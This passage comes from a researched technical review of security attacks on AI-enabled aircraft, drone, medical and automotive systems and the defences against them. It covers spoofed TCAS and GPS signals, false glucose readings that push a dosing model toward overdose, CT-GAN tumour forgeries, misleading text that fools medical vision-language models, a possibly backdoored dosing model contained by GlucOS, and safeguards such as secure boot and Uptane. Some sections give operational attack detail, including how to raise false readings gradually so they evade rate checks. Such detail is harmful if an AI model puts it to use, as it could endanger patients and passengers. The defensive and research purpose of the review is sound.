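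Their equipment could reply 28 microseconds sooner than a real aircraft would. Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond, and the distance calculation halves the time for the journey out and back:

28 × 300 ÷ 2 = 4,200 metres

An attacker 4.2 kilometres from an airliner could make a false aircraft appear right next to it. In 200 trials, the order to climb or descend came within 20 seconds. Longo and colleagues calculate that an airliner cruising at 950 km/h covers 4.2 kilometres in 16 seconds, giving the attack about an 80% chance of success.

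A ground attacker would rarely meet the combination of conditions behind that figure, since airliners usually cruise about 10 kilometres up, out of range. The exposed aircraft are those climbing from or approaching an airport, and their lower speed helps the attacker. At 460 km/h, a common limit at low altitude, an aircraft takes 33 seconds to cover the same distance, longer than any delay in the trials.

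The team also switched off the climb and descend orders by imitating a ground station, which worked every time and needs less skill. But the tests were run without other radio traffic. A real attacker would need a powerful transmitter, a way to pick out the target's signals and precise knowledge of its position.

*Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, assesses both weaknesses. Airlines can fix the switch-off flaw by upgrading to ACAS X or to a newer radio transponder, but the false-aircraft flaw has no fix. CISA judged that attackers were unlikely to exploit either flaw outside a laboratory.

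Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, eight aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport reported orders to avoid an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts went on for three hours, and three of the aircraft broke off their landings. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from public flight data and radio recordings. The intruder's reported altitude was almost always the same. If it had been a stationary transponder that replied normally, circles drawn around the aircraft at the reported distances would have met at one point, but they didn't. A ground transmitter that replied too early would explain the pattern, and the team built one in a laboratory that made a target appear 1.9 kilometres closer than it was.

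They call the events consistent with a deliberate cyberattack. They also cite a congressional letter saying the FAA had traced the interference to the US Secret Service's counter-drone equipment near the approach path. If so, there may have been no malicious attacker, but ground equipment would still have sent orders to airliners carrying passengers. That weakens the view that such interference can happen only in a laboratory.

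Repeated false alarms can also lead pilots to switch off a safety system. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 Airbus A320 pilots flew a simulator while researchers faked signals to three safety systems, including TCAS. In 38% of cases, the pilots switched off the affected system, which would have left them without its protection against a real danger.

A learned collision-avoidance system would be just as exposed. An attacker wouldn't need an adversarial example, because the network would correctly calculate how to avoid an aircraft that isn't there. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) describes simulated attacks of this kind on the official ACAS X code. They triggered an alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% at lower altitudes. The affected aircraft strayed from their paths by 590 feet (180 metres) on average. A better protection would be to check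 the replies against physical measurements, such as the angle from which the signal arrives, because a transmitter on the ground would have difficulty imitating an aircraft overhead.

### False satellite positions

Interference with satellite navigation is already routine. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the aircraft loses its satellite position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones. As with the laser scanner implant, missing data is easier to handle than false data. An airliner that loses GPS can use its motion sensors and radio beacons, but a spoofed receiver may report a wrong position without warning.

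GPS signal losses have risen by 60% since 2023, according to Nick Careen's *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a 2026 presentation for the airline association IATA. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing had affected 41,000 flights in one month, a little over 1% of world traffic at the 2025 level. These figures differ so much partly because ICAO counted recorded events, while the working group estimated affected flights.

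Spoofing near Dallas in 2022 contributed to more than 230 delayed departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). The FAA still does not continuously monitor for such interference and investigates incidents only after someone reports them. Most interference now occurs near conflict zones, where airliners are often not the intended target.

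GPS interference can endanger flights as well as delay them. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical flight crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS. That sequence alone doesn't prove the jamming caused the crash. False GPS positions can also trigger warnings of high ground that isn't there, because the warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map.

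The effect of a false GPS position on a learned function depends on how the function uses it. A camera-based landing system might use GPS to decide where in the image to search for the runway, and a false position could then make it miss the runway or select a parallel one. If the system finds the runway from the image alone, its result could instead reveal that the GPS position is wrong. A designer who feeds GPS into the vision model to improve its accuracy may therefore lose the camera as an independent check on GPS.

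### What researchers have shown on airliners

| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing gives airliners false positions | Reports from flights in service | Demonstrated in flight |
| A radio transmitter can create a false aircraft on TCAS | Certified equipment in a shielded box | Demonstrated in a laboratory |
| Someone has done this deliberately to airliners | Flight data from Washington | Inference, with a disputed cause |
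| An attacker can reach the flight controls from the passenger network | Study of the 787's code | Inference, which Boeing rejects |
| Malware on a maintenance laptop can alter flight-critical software | Known weaknesses in loading and supply | Inference |
| False signals can mislead a flight-critical learned model | Tests on cars and drones | Inference, since airliners don't appear to have one |

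Public demonstrations of attacks on whole airliners are rare partly because regulators and industry discourage them. The FAA told GAO that independent tests on aircraft in service could corrupt their systems and endanger safety. The US manufacturers' association similarly calls direct tests of operational aircraft the "very last" option (AIA, 2021). This caution is reasonable, but it makes the lack of a public attack weak evidence that one would fail.

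### Drones

Small drones have fewer of these barriers. Their flight software usually doesn't have to meet an assurance level, and malware on the computer that runs the neural network could send the drone to a false landing pad with commands that look normal. Attackers and researchers can both search for flaws in the autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot, because their code is open. In 2019 a team led by Purdue University reported 89 cases in which the two autopilots accepted settings or commands that could make a vehicle unstable. Both can require signed messages from the ground station, but operators have to switch this on.

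Ordinary malware can also infect a ground station. In 2011 *Wired* reported that a keylogger, a program that records what people type, had infected the cockpits at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predator and Reaper drones remotely. It kept coming back after technicians removed it. The US Air Force later described it as a common program for stealing passwords and said it had spread on portable drives to a support system separate from flight control. Pilots never lost control of a drone. The case shows that malware unrelated to drones can get into a military ground station that is cut off from the internet, but it doesn't show that the malware could have controlled a drone.

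In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre reported 16 firmware flaws in drones from DJI, the largest drone manufacturer. The researchers could trigger 14 of them through the operator's phone, and some would crash the drone in flight. DJI fixed the flaws before the findings were published.

In 2015, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST played sound at 15 types of gyroscope and disturbed seven. A drone with one of the vulnerable types crashed in all 20 trials, but the speaker was mounted on the drone. The team calculated that a much louder source might work from about 37 metres. A second drone with a different gyroscope kept flying.

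A drone has little time to recover from an attack that falsifies its gyroscope readings. PX4's fastest control loop runs 400 times a second, as Zhang and colleagues note, so it makes about 13 corrections for each image from a camera that takes 30 a second. A neural network that processes the camera's images can't correct a false reading before the motors respond to it.

Satellite spoofing works more slowly but from farther away. In 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false signals to a hovering helicopter drone from more than half a kilometre away. The signals made the drone appear to be climbing, so its controller made it dive until a safety pilot took over. Small errors in the same direction can also build up, as in a car's Kalman filter. If false signals shift the position by 10 centimetres per update, five times a second, the drone is 30 metres off course after a minute.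 A camera that tracks the ground could reveal the drift, unless the software uses the false position to correct the camera's estimate.

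## Assessing medical devices

Patients and hospitals assemble many AI-enabled medical devices after the sale, so these devices are never tested and certified as complete systems, as an airliner and its sensors are. Someone with diabetes might install a dosing app on their own phone, then connect a glucose sensor from one company and an insulin pump from another. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app that works with nine models of continuous glucose sensor and every approved finger-prick meter. Its developer can test the dosing model thoroughly and still not know which meter, phone or home router will supply the data.

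Rating each part separately can also hide a risk. One flaw might let an attacker change a meter's readings, while another lets them read, but not alter, data on the phone. The second flaw looks minor on its own, but if the phone data show when the patient last ate and took insulin, the attacker can choose false readings that fit those meals and doses.

IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, can take its images from a Topcon camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known security flaws in the camera, but Windows 7 has several. IDx-DR's developers had assessed the security of their own software but not of the camera.

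### How a false reading leads to an overdose

In a cloud-based glucose system, a reading passes through several products before it affects the dose, and an attacker can change it at any of them:

| Place | How the reading could change |
|---|---|
| Glucose sensor or meter | A firmware flaw, or electromagnetic interference from nearby |
| Bluetooth link to the phone | An attacker within radio range intercepts and replaces it |
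| Phone | Malware alters the stored or displayed value |
| Home router and internet connection | An attacker alters the data on its way to the server |
| Cloud service | A flaw in the interface that accepts data from apps |

A simplified version of the sum that many patients do by hand shows the effect:

correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin

Suppose the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. A patient at 90 needs no correction. If a false reading shows 180, the formula gives (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units, enough to lower glucose by 70, from 90 to 20. Anything below 70 counts as hypoglycaemia, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. The liver would release some glucose in response, and a patient who noticed the symptoms could eat sugar, but a sleeping patient might not notice. As long as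 the false readings stay high, the software also cannot detect that the insulin is working, and may deliver more.

Any sensible dosing algorithm responds to high glucose with more insulin, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the model works. The attack also works on a model with no flaws, because the dose would be right if the patient's glucose really were 180. Similarly, a collision-avoidance system can steer correctly in response to a false aircraft signal.

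### A black-box test on six patients' data

Karthik Pattabiraman's group at the University of British Columbia, which includes Elnawawy, tested how reliably false readings mislead a prediction model. DreaMed's model is secret, so the group used a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose was recorded about every five minutes for eight weeks. The group tested a personal model for each patient and one model trained on all six.

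The simulated attacker could change only the continuous sensor's readings. They could see meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results on the phone, but didn't know the model's structure, its parameters or its training data. A software tool searched for false readings that would make the model predict high glucose, defined as above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 after a meal. The results varied widely between patients:

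| True state | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose, fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Normal glucose, after a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low glucose, fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low glucose, after a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

Low-glucose cases are the most dangerous because those patients need sugar, but the system would recommend insulin. Attacks succeeded less often after meals because the higher threshold required larger changes. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients' richer histories made their models more resistant to attack. If so, a single risk score for a device could understate the risk to some users.

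The experiment tested only the effect on the glucose prediction, without calculating insulin doses or connecting a pump. The group assumed, citing earlier research, that an attacker could break into the Bluetooth link. The "black-box" label also has limits, because the search tool ranks possible readings by their effect on the prediction, so a real attacker would probably need to query the model or a similar one. The false readings had to stay below 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the data, but the paper describes no limit on how fast they could change. Real glucose rarely moves by more than about 20 mg/dL in five minutes, so a simple check might reject a sudden jump from 60 to 200 mg/dL. An attacker could raise the readings gradually to avoid this check.

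### Limiting what an untrusted model can do

GlucOS (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), an insulin-delivery system from the University of California, Davis, addresses the opposite case, in which the readings are genuine but the dosing model is malicious. It lets patients load any model, even one that might contain a backdoor, and limits how much insulin the model can deliver.

Every five minutes, two models in GlucOS each calculate an insulin rate. The untrusted model can predict a meal and dose ahead of it. The other is a simple PID controller that responds only to measured glucose and the insulin already in the body. GlucOS compares what the two would have delivered over the past three hours. The untrusted model controls the pump as long as its total exceeds the PID controller's by no more than three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin, the steady supply a person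 needs even without eating. Beyond that, GlucOS cuts the dose to fit the limit.

The limit assumes that all correct dosing algorithms deliver about the same total over a long enough period, because food determines how much insulin a patient needs. A good predictive model differs mainly in its timing. If a patient's background rate is 0.8 units an hour, the model can run 2.4 units ahead. If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose the body produces by itself can use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. The patient's glucose might still fall too low, but the limit would stop the model from delivering 20 units at once.

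GlucOS has two further safeguards. One compares the commands that reach the pump with those the core software issued, because a faulty pump driver could send the same dose twice. The other stops insulin delivery if glucose falls 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, and hands control to the patient if this lasts more than two hours.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual patients, using a malicious model that gave ten times the correct dose:

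| Model | Average time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Honest model, no limit | 88.44% |
| Malicious model, no limit | 0% |
| Malicious model, with the limit | 78.22% |

Doctors recommend a time in range of at least 70%. With a non-malicious model, the limit had little effect on adults, whose time in range fell from 93.49% to 92.88%. In adolescents it fell from 85.23% to 82.38%, which removed most of the predictive model's benefit, since the simple controller alone achieved 81.98%. The tests covered extreme overdoses and underdoses, but not a subtler malicious model that always stays just inside the limit.

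Seven people used GlucOS in daily life, but only one used it to deliver insulin. In a week with the predictive model, he spent no time in hypoglycaemia, and GlucOS used the simple controller's commands 27.1% of the time. The other six received only its warnings, which predict low glucose 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, their average time in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. Nobody attacked the system during these trials, so the evidence that it withstands a malicious model comes from simulation.

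Venugopalan and colleagues exclude tampered glucose sensors, pump hardware, the phone's operating system and the links between devices from their threat model, so GlucOS would probably not stop the attack that Pattabiraman's group simulated. The simple controller would receive the same false reading as the predictive model and recommend more insulin, so their recommendations would agree. The check for rapidly falling glucose wouldn't help either, because the false readings stay high while the patient's real glucose drops. A designer who adopts GlucOS still needs a way to check the readings, such as an occasional finger-prick test.

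### What "susceptible" means in a review of 15 devices

Many AI-enabled medical devices depend on other companies' equipment. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Mitra, Hallajiyan, Pattabiraman and colleagues reviewed 15 AI-enabled devices that the US regulator had authorised, from insulin apps to cancer-detection software. They reported that 11 were susceptible to false data injection.

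That is also the number of devices for which their table cites a known weakness in a compatible third-party product or connection. "Susceptible" therefore appears to mean that the researchers found both a published attack on a similar type of model and a possible way to reach the device's inputs. They didn't attack any of the devices, and for about half they had to guess what type of model the manufacturer used.

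For the other four devices, the table lists only a Bluetooth or internet connection, with no specific flaw. They may still have flaws, because what reviewers find depends on how widely they search. In the 2024 study, the group found no known weakness in the sensors that work with d-Nav, an insulin-dosing app. The 2025 review also considers flaws in Android, the operating system of many patients' phones, and therefore counts d-Nav as susceptible.

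A listed weakness may also be irrelevant to a particular hospital. For GI Genius, which detects lesions in endoscopy video, the 2024 study cites a flaw in one brand of endoscope, which hospitals using another brand don't have. The figure of 11 out of 15 is best read as a count of devices that need closer examination, not an estimate of how many an attacker could compromise.

### SAMD and the analyst's shortlist

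Searching for such weaknesses by hand is slow, so Hallajiyan and colleagues built the SAMD tool, presented in May 2026, to automate much of the security part of an STPA-Sec analysis. It first extracts the names of technologies, such as Bluetooth or an operating system, from a device's documents. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten of the newest entries from CVE, a public list of known software flaws. A language model then selects the flaws that an attacker could plausibly use to inject false data and writes an attack scenario for each.

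In tests on five devices cleared for sale in the US, SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents, and every one it listed was correct. It did less well at selecting flaws:

| Device | What its software does | Flaws SAMD kept | Relevant after a manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 |
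| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 |
| Total | | 57 | 36 |

The tool's reported precision of 63.2% means that 36 of 57 flaws were relevant. Those 57 remained after the language model had filtered 165 search results, so only 22% of the original results were relevant.

An analyst should therefore use SAMD's output as a list of leads. The team estimates that a person needs about two minutes to judge each flaw, so checking the 57 that SAMD kept would take just under two hours, compared with five and a half for all 165. The 21 irrelevant flaws take up about 40 minutes of the analyst's time, but missing a relevant flaw could be much more serious. The team checked 22 of the 108 flaws that SAMD had rejected and found none that mattered. This is encouraging, but if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of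 22 would have missed them all about 5% of the time.

The tool searches only the newest entries, so it can also miss older flaws. Of the 36 relevant flaws it found, 35 dated from 2025. Hospitals often keep equipment for many years, and an old flaw in a computer like the one supplied with the Topcon camera may not appear among the ten newest. The tool may also list few flaws because a device's documents name few technologies. KIDScore D3's papers named only two, and SAMD kept one flaw. Manufacturers keep many components confidential, so a company that runs SAMD on its own full specifications should get a more complete list than an outsider.

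Two other language models judged 32 of the 36 attack scenarios correct, or 89%. Averaging the five devices' scores gives a higher figure, 95.3%, because IDx-DR, which had nearly half the scenarios, scored only 76.5%. The judges checked whether the steps fitted the device and the flaw, which doesn't prove that the attack would work. The list is still useful because 14 of the relevant flaws had no patch yet, and a manufacturer might have to warn customers against connecting the affected product.

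### Adding and removing tumours in scans

Medical images pass through a similar chain of products. A CT scanner sends its images over the hospital's network to a storage system, from which radiologists and AI programs retrieve them. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that malware on this route could add lung tumours to a scan or remove them.

CT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. It cuts a small cube out of a three-dimensional scan, generates a new centre that fits the surrounding tissue, and pastes the cube back. To remove a tumour, it uses a second network trained on tissue with only tiny, harmless nodules. The process runs automatically, so malware could alter a scan before anyone looked at it.

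Three radiologists, who didn't know about the manipulation, and an AI program that had won a million-dollar competition examined 30 scans with added tumours and 30 with tumours removed:

| | Diagnosed cancer after tumours were added | Found no cancer after tumours were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, 90 readings of each type | 89 | 81 |
| AI program, 30 scans of each type | 30 | 26 |

The AI still found cancer in four of the patients whose scans CT-GAN had altered to remove tumours, according to the paper's table, although the text describes the AI as completely fooled. Even after a warning, the radiologists couldn't reliably tell false tumours from real ones, and some called real tumours fake. Removing tumours may be more dangerous than adding them, because a biopsy can expose a false tumour, but a doctor has no reason to order one for a tumour that doesn't appear in the scan.

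With a hospital's permission, the team also hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. Installation took 30 seconds, and the device intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. An attacker could therefore have reached the hospital's scans without touching the diagnostic AI. The supplier of the storage software, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that hospitals didn't usually encrypt this traffic. However, the test covered only one hospital in 2019, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is today.

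Making such forgeries has since become easier. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add or remove lesions realistically, and presents a collection of forgeries covering 19 conditions. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* cites a 2025 test in which 17 radiologists spotted 41% of entirely artificial chest X-rays, and 75% once they knew that some were artificial. *HexMIL* (2026) reports that detection software struggles with forgeries from image generators whose output was not in its training data.

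### Tests on newer diagnostic models

Like some newer driving systems, many newer diagnostic programs are vision-language models. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the background of medical images and left the diseased area unchanged. They prepared the changes on freely available models, then tested them on others without access to those models' internals. An AI judge scored how well the attack produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 against InternVL 8B, an open model, and about 0.46 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was harder to mislead. Newer versions of these models may respond differently.

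An attacker who can compute a model's gradients has more control over the result. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), a gradient-based attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary medical vision-language models to about 25%, while models trained on attacked images stayed much more accurate.

Written words can mislead medical models, as signs misled driving models. In a test on 52 skin lesions, reported in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, one misleading word reduced the accuracy of three models from between 58% and 62% to nearly zero. The attack worked both as text on the image and in the file's hidden metadata. The models gave the same wrong answer in at least 98% of repeated queries, without reporting less confidence, so repeating a query wouldn't expose the attack. The models were unsuitable for diagnosis even without an attacker. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 22 of 26 melanomas in unaltered images.

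A model can also appear to resist an attack because it doesn't detect the disease at all. In *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial lung nodules up to 30 millimetres wide into 55 CT scans and questioned seven public models about them. Four showed no consistent response, even though the nodules were still present in the data they received. One of these, CT-CHAT, had done better than chance at distinguishing real scans with nodules from those without. Its performance didn't change when the researchers removed the nodules, so it must have relied on something else in the images. Anyone who tests a diagnostic model's resistance to false tumours should first check that it responds to real ones.

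### Harm to patients

Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood-glucose management system. Manufacturers have nevertheless recalled insulin pumps because of security flaws, though a recall does not show that anyone exploited the flaw. Mitra and colleagues found one recall, in the most serious category, that concerned remote controls and affected more than 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings a stranger nearby might have been able to change.

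The same team counted more than 1,460 reports of problems with AI-enabled devices in the US regulator's records for 2015 to 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Some reports on the Dario glucose meter describe readings higher than those from other meters or a hospital. Faults like these occur without an attacker, but a report of a falsified reading would look much the same. An attack could therefore be recorded as a malfunction, though nothing in the team's analysis suggests that one has been.

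Malware has contributed to at least one patient's death by making data unavailable. In June 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted the laboratories of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attackers did not need to falsify a result or know anything about a medical device. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that the attack had caused a long wait for a blood test result, and that this wait was one of several factors in a patient's death.

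## Keeping malicious code and false data out

Malware and false data only work if the machine accepts them as genuine. Most preventive controls therefore check where code or data came from, starting when the computer switches on. These checks can't show that approved code is harmless or that a genuine sensor's reading is true, so each control still allows some attacks.

### Secure boot

With secure boot, a computer checks its software every time it starts. The first program, stored in read-only memory on the chip, verifies the next program's digital signature with a key, or the fingerprint of a key, that the manufacturer stored permanently in the chip. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the driving software. Engineers call the unchangeable part the hardware root of trust, because every later check depends on it. If malware has altered a stored program, the signature no longer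 matches and the program doesn't run.

The main drawback of checking software at start-up is the delay. If the driving software and its models take up 4 gigabytes and the computer checks one gigabyte a second, starting the car takes four seconds longer. A designer can start the basic functions first and check the models before the car moves off. Skipping the check on the models would save time but could let the car run an altered object detector, which is as dangerous as altered code.

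Secure boot doesn't stop Rowhammer or malware that takes over a program after it has started. An attacker who opens the computer may also be able to skip the boot check with a voltage glitch, as researchers did with Tesla's computer. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, put the cost of equipment at tens of dollars for voltage glitching and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses. Researchers have also disrupted safety-certified chips that run the same code on two processor cores and compare the results.

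Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and four attacked a cryptographic calculation. Ten selected attacks can't show how common each type is, but they suggest that designers should lock debug ports before strengthening encryption.

The boot code can also contain flaws. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code that many computers run first when they start. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), attackers can use the flaw to bypass Secure Boot. It affects servers that load their operating system over a network, so it does not directly threaten a car's driving computer.

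### Signed updates and one stolen key

A manufacturer's signature does not protect against an attacker who has stolen the signing key. Uptane, which *zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes as the industry standard for over-the-air updates, limits the damage by dividing the work between two servers.

The Image repository lists all approved software, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. Its most important keys stay offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe. The Director repository specifies which files each car should install. It responds to cars automatically, so its keys have to be online, where an intruder could steal them. A control unit that performs full verification installs a file only if the signed information from both repositories matches.

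Suppose an attacker breaks into the Director server and steals its online keys, including the one that signs installation instructions. The brake control unit is running version 7 of its software.

1. The attacker instructs the car to install malware. The malware isn't on the Image repository's signed list, so the brake unit rejects it.
2. The attacker then chooses version 5, which is genuine but has a known flaw. Each version has a release counter, signed offline, and the unit rejects any version whose counter is lower than the current one. This works only if the manufacturer raised the counter when it fixed the flaw.
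3. Finally, the attacker selects genuine versions for different units that don't work together. Uptane can't rule out this "mix-and-match" attack, which might disable the car.

The result is much worse if the brake unit has a slow processor and performs only partial verification. It then checks only the Director's signature, so an attacker with the stolen key can install malware if they can also send data on the car's internal network. A threat model should therefore list every unit that uses partial verification. Brake and steering units justify the cost of a processor that can do the full check.

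Uptane's deployment guide recommends requiring several signatures for the most powerful roles. With its suggested numbers, other stolen keys have these effects:

| Stolen key | What the thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| One of four keys that approve files in the Image repository | Nothing alone, because approval takes three |
| One of eight Root keys, which replace all other keys | Nothing alone, because a replacement takes five |
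| A supplier's key | Sign malware for that supplier's units, but not deliver it without also breaking into both servers |
| A control unit's own key | Send false reports about the software on that unit |

If each of the four approval keys had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing three or more would be about 4 in a million. Thefts are rarely independent, though, and the chance is much higher if the keys are kept in the same office safe.

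If keys are stolen from the Director, the manufacturer uses the Root keys to replace them. The guide recommends that owners then take their cars to a dealer, because units with partial verification can't securely replace keys over the air. Until an owner does, those units still accept instructions signed with the stolen keys.

*zk-ScalHard* warns that Uptane's Director must verify about 100 signatures whenever a car with 100 control units checks in. If a million cars check in once a day, that is roughly 1,200 signatures a second. One modern processor core can verify several thousand a second, so the load alone is a weak reason to avoid Uptane. Design errors are a more serious concern. Formal analyses, which test Uptane mathematically against combinations of stolen keys, found several flaws. The researchers reported them to the Uptane Alliance, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of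 Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025).

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes far simpler weaknesses in one car. In tests, researchers found private keys in the software of its telematics unit. The keys let them intercept the unit's connection to the cloud and add malicious code to an update, which another unit in the car then ran. The connection was encrypted, but the receiving unit evidently had no effective check on the update itself.

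### Separating infotainment from driving

An infotainment unit runs apps and connects to phones, so designers should expect malware to reach it. The gateway limits what that malware can do. For example, the gateway might send the car's speed to the display but block any steering commands from the infotainment unit.

Separation is strongest when infotainment and driving run on different computers with their own memory, which also keeps Rowhammer code away from the driving models. Separate hardware costs more, and Breier and Hou describe an industry moving in the opposite direction, from many small control units to a few central computers with permanent outside connections. On a shared chip, separation depends on a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, and a flaw in it could remove that separation.

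Attackers can also target the gateway. On another car in the 2025 tests, the researchers took over the gateway through a maintenance connection and a known flaw in its operating system. They then used it to alter the firmware of the body control module, which typically runs functions such as locks and lights. The module required an access code, but the code was stored in its own firmware. The researchers needed physical access to the gateway, which makes this a poor way to attack a whole fleet. Each control unit should still check the signature on new firmware, even when it arrives through the gateway.

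### Authenticated CAN messages

To protect messages on the CAN bus, the sender uses a secret key to compute a message authentication code, a short value that depends on every bit of the message. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. This stops a thief from imitating a control unit with a device attached to the wires behind a headlight.

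A classic CAN message carries only 64 bits of data, so a 64-bit authentication code needs a second message. *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) calculates the effect for a car with eight control units, whose controllers for cruise control, lane keeping and the driveline receive sensor readings every 20 milliseconds. The bus could not deliver all its messages on time when every reading had a code, but without codes a simulated attacker took over both speed and steering. The researchers therefore authenticated readings only at intervals, which used 68% of the network's capacity. This limits how far false readings can push the car's estimates before the next authenticated reading arrives.

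A shorter code is another option. A common setting in the car industry's SecOC standard uses 24 bits, which allow about 16.8 million different codes. An attacker who guesses 1,000 times a second would need 4.7 hours on average to get one false message accepted, and the failed attempts should set off an alarm long before that. The newer CAN FD carries up to 64 bytes per message, so it has room for a full code.

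Each message also needs a counter, or an attacker could record a genuine braking command and resend it later. If the counter returned to zero whenever the car started, recordings from earlier journeys would become valid again. The design in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) therefore stores the counter in flash memory, which retains data without power.

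Breier and Hou stress that such schemes assume each control unit keeps its keys secret. If every car of a model uses the same key, an attacker can buy a second-hand unit and extract the key at leisure. Separate keys for each car prevent this, but workshops then need a secure way to load the right keys into replacement parts. Authentication also fails when the attacker controls the legitimate sender, as Keen Security Lab did on a Tesla.

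### Camera and laser-scanner links

RoboTack can work by changing images on the cable between the camera and the driving computer. The design in *Signing Right Away* (2025), which resembles an industry framework for camera security, would stop that version of the attack. The camera and the computer first prove their identities to each other. The camera then encrypts the images and adds an authentication code to each packet or frame. A device on the cable can't change a pixel without invalidating the code, and a replacement camera without the right keys can't connect.

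How much delay the codes add depends on where they go. With one code per frame, the computer can't verify any of the image until the last line arrives, which takes up to 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. An object detector that needs the whole frame must wait that long anyway, so the code adds only the time for the final check. Software that processes lines as they arrive needs a code on each packet instead.

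Measurements on a simpler sensor suggest that the cryptography can be very fast. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) followed four bytes from a motion sensor through dedicated circuits:

| Step | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Reading the sensor | 49.01 |
| Encryption | 0.15 |
| Decryption and authentication | 0.17 |
| Whole path, including transport | 51.91 |

Encryption and authentication took 0.6% of the total. This result doesn't transfer directly to camera frames, which are roughly a million times larger. However, a prototype in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) handled 30 encrypted frames a second, the most its image sensor could supply. It signed each recording only once, whereas a car has to verify every frame before using it. For laser scanners that send data over Ethernet, the MACsec standard protects each packet in hardware and adds up to 32 bytes, about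 2% of a 1,500-byte packet.

PlaxidityX's worry that protection could slow down camera video therefore applies mainly to systems that do the cryptographic calculations in software. With dedicated circuits, the larger drawback is the need for new chips at both ends of the cable. Protected links don't help against malware on the driving computer, which receives the images after decryption, or an implant in the sensor, which changes the data before encryption.

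### Attestation and three gaps in sensor security

Attestation lets one component prove cryptographically to another which code it is running. For example, a driving computer sends a sensor a random number. Protected hardware in the sensor computes a fingerprint of the sensor's code and signs it together with the number. The computer then checks the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, malware can't reuse an old answer.

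Fingerprinting a sensor's firmware takes too long to repeat for every scan. If the sensor has 32 megabytes of firmware and can process 100 megabytes a second, the fingerprint takes about a third of a second, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels almost 5 metres. A practical system would check at start-up and then at intervals, and malware could act unnoticed between checks. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) describes a system that checks and repairs a car's control units while the car is running, but it considers only malware stored in flash memory. Malware that exists only in working memory disappears when the car restarts, but it could cause a crash before then.

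Hallyburton and Pajic, whose implant made a vehicle drive into a barrel, identify three gaps in the protection of sensors.

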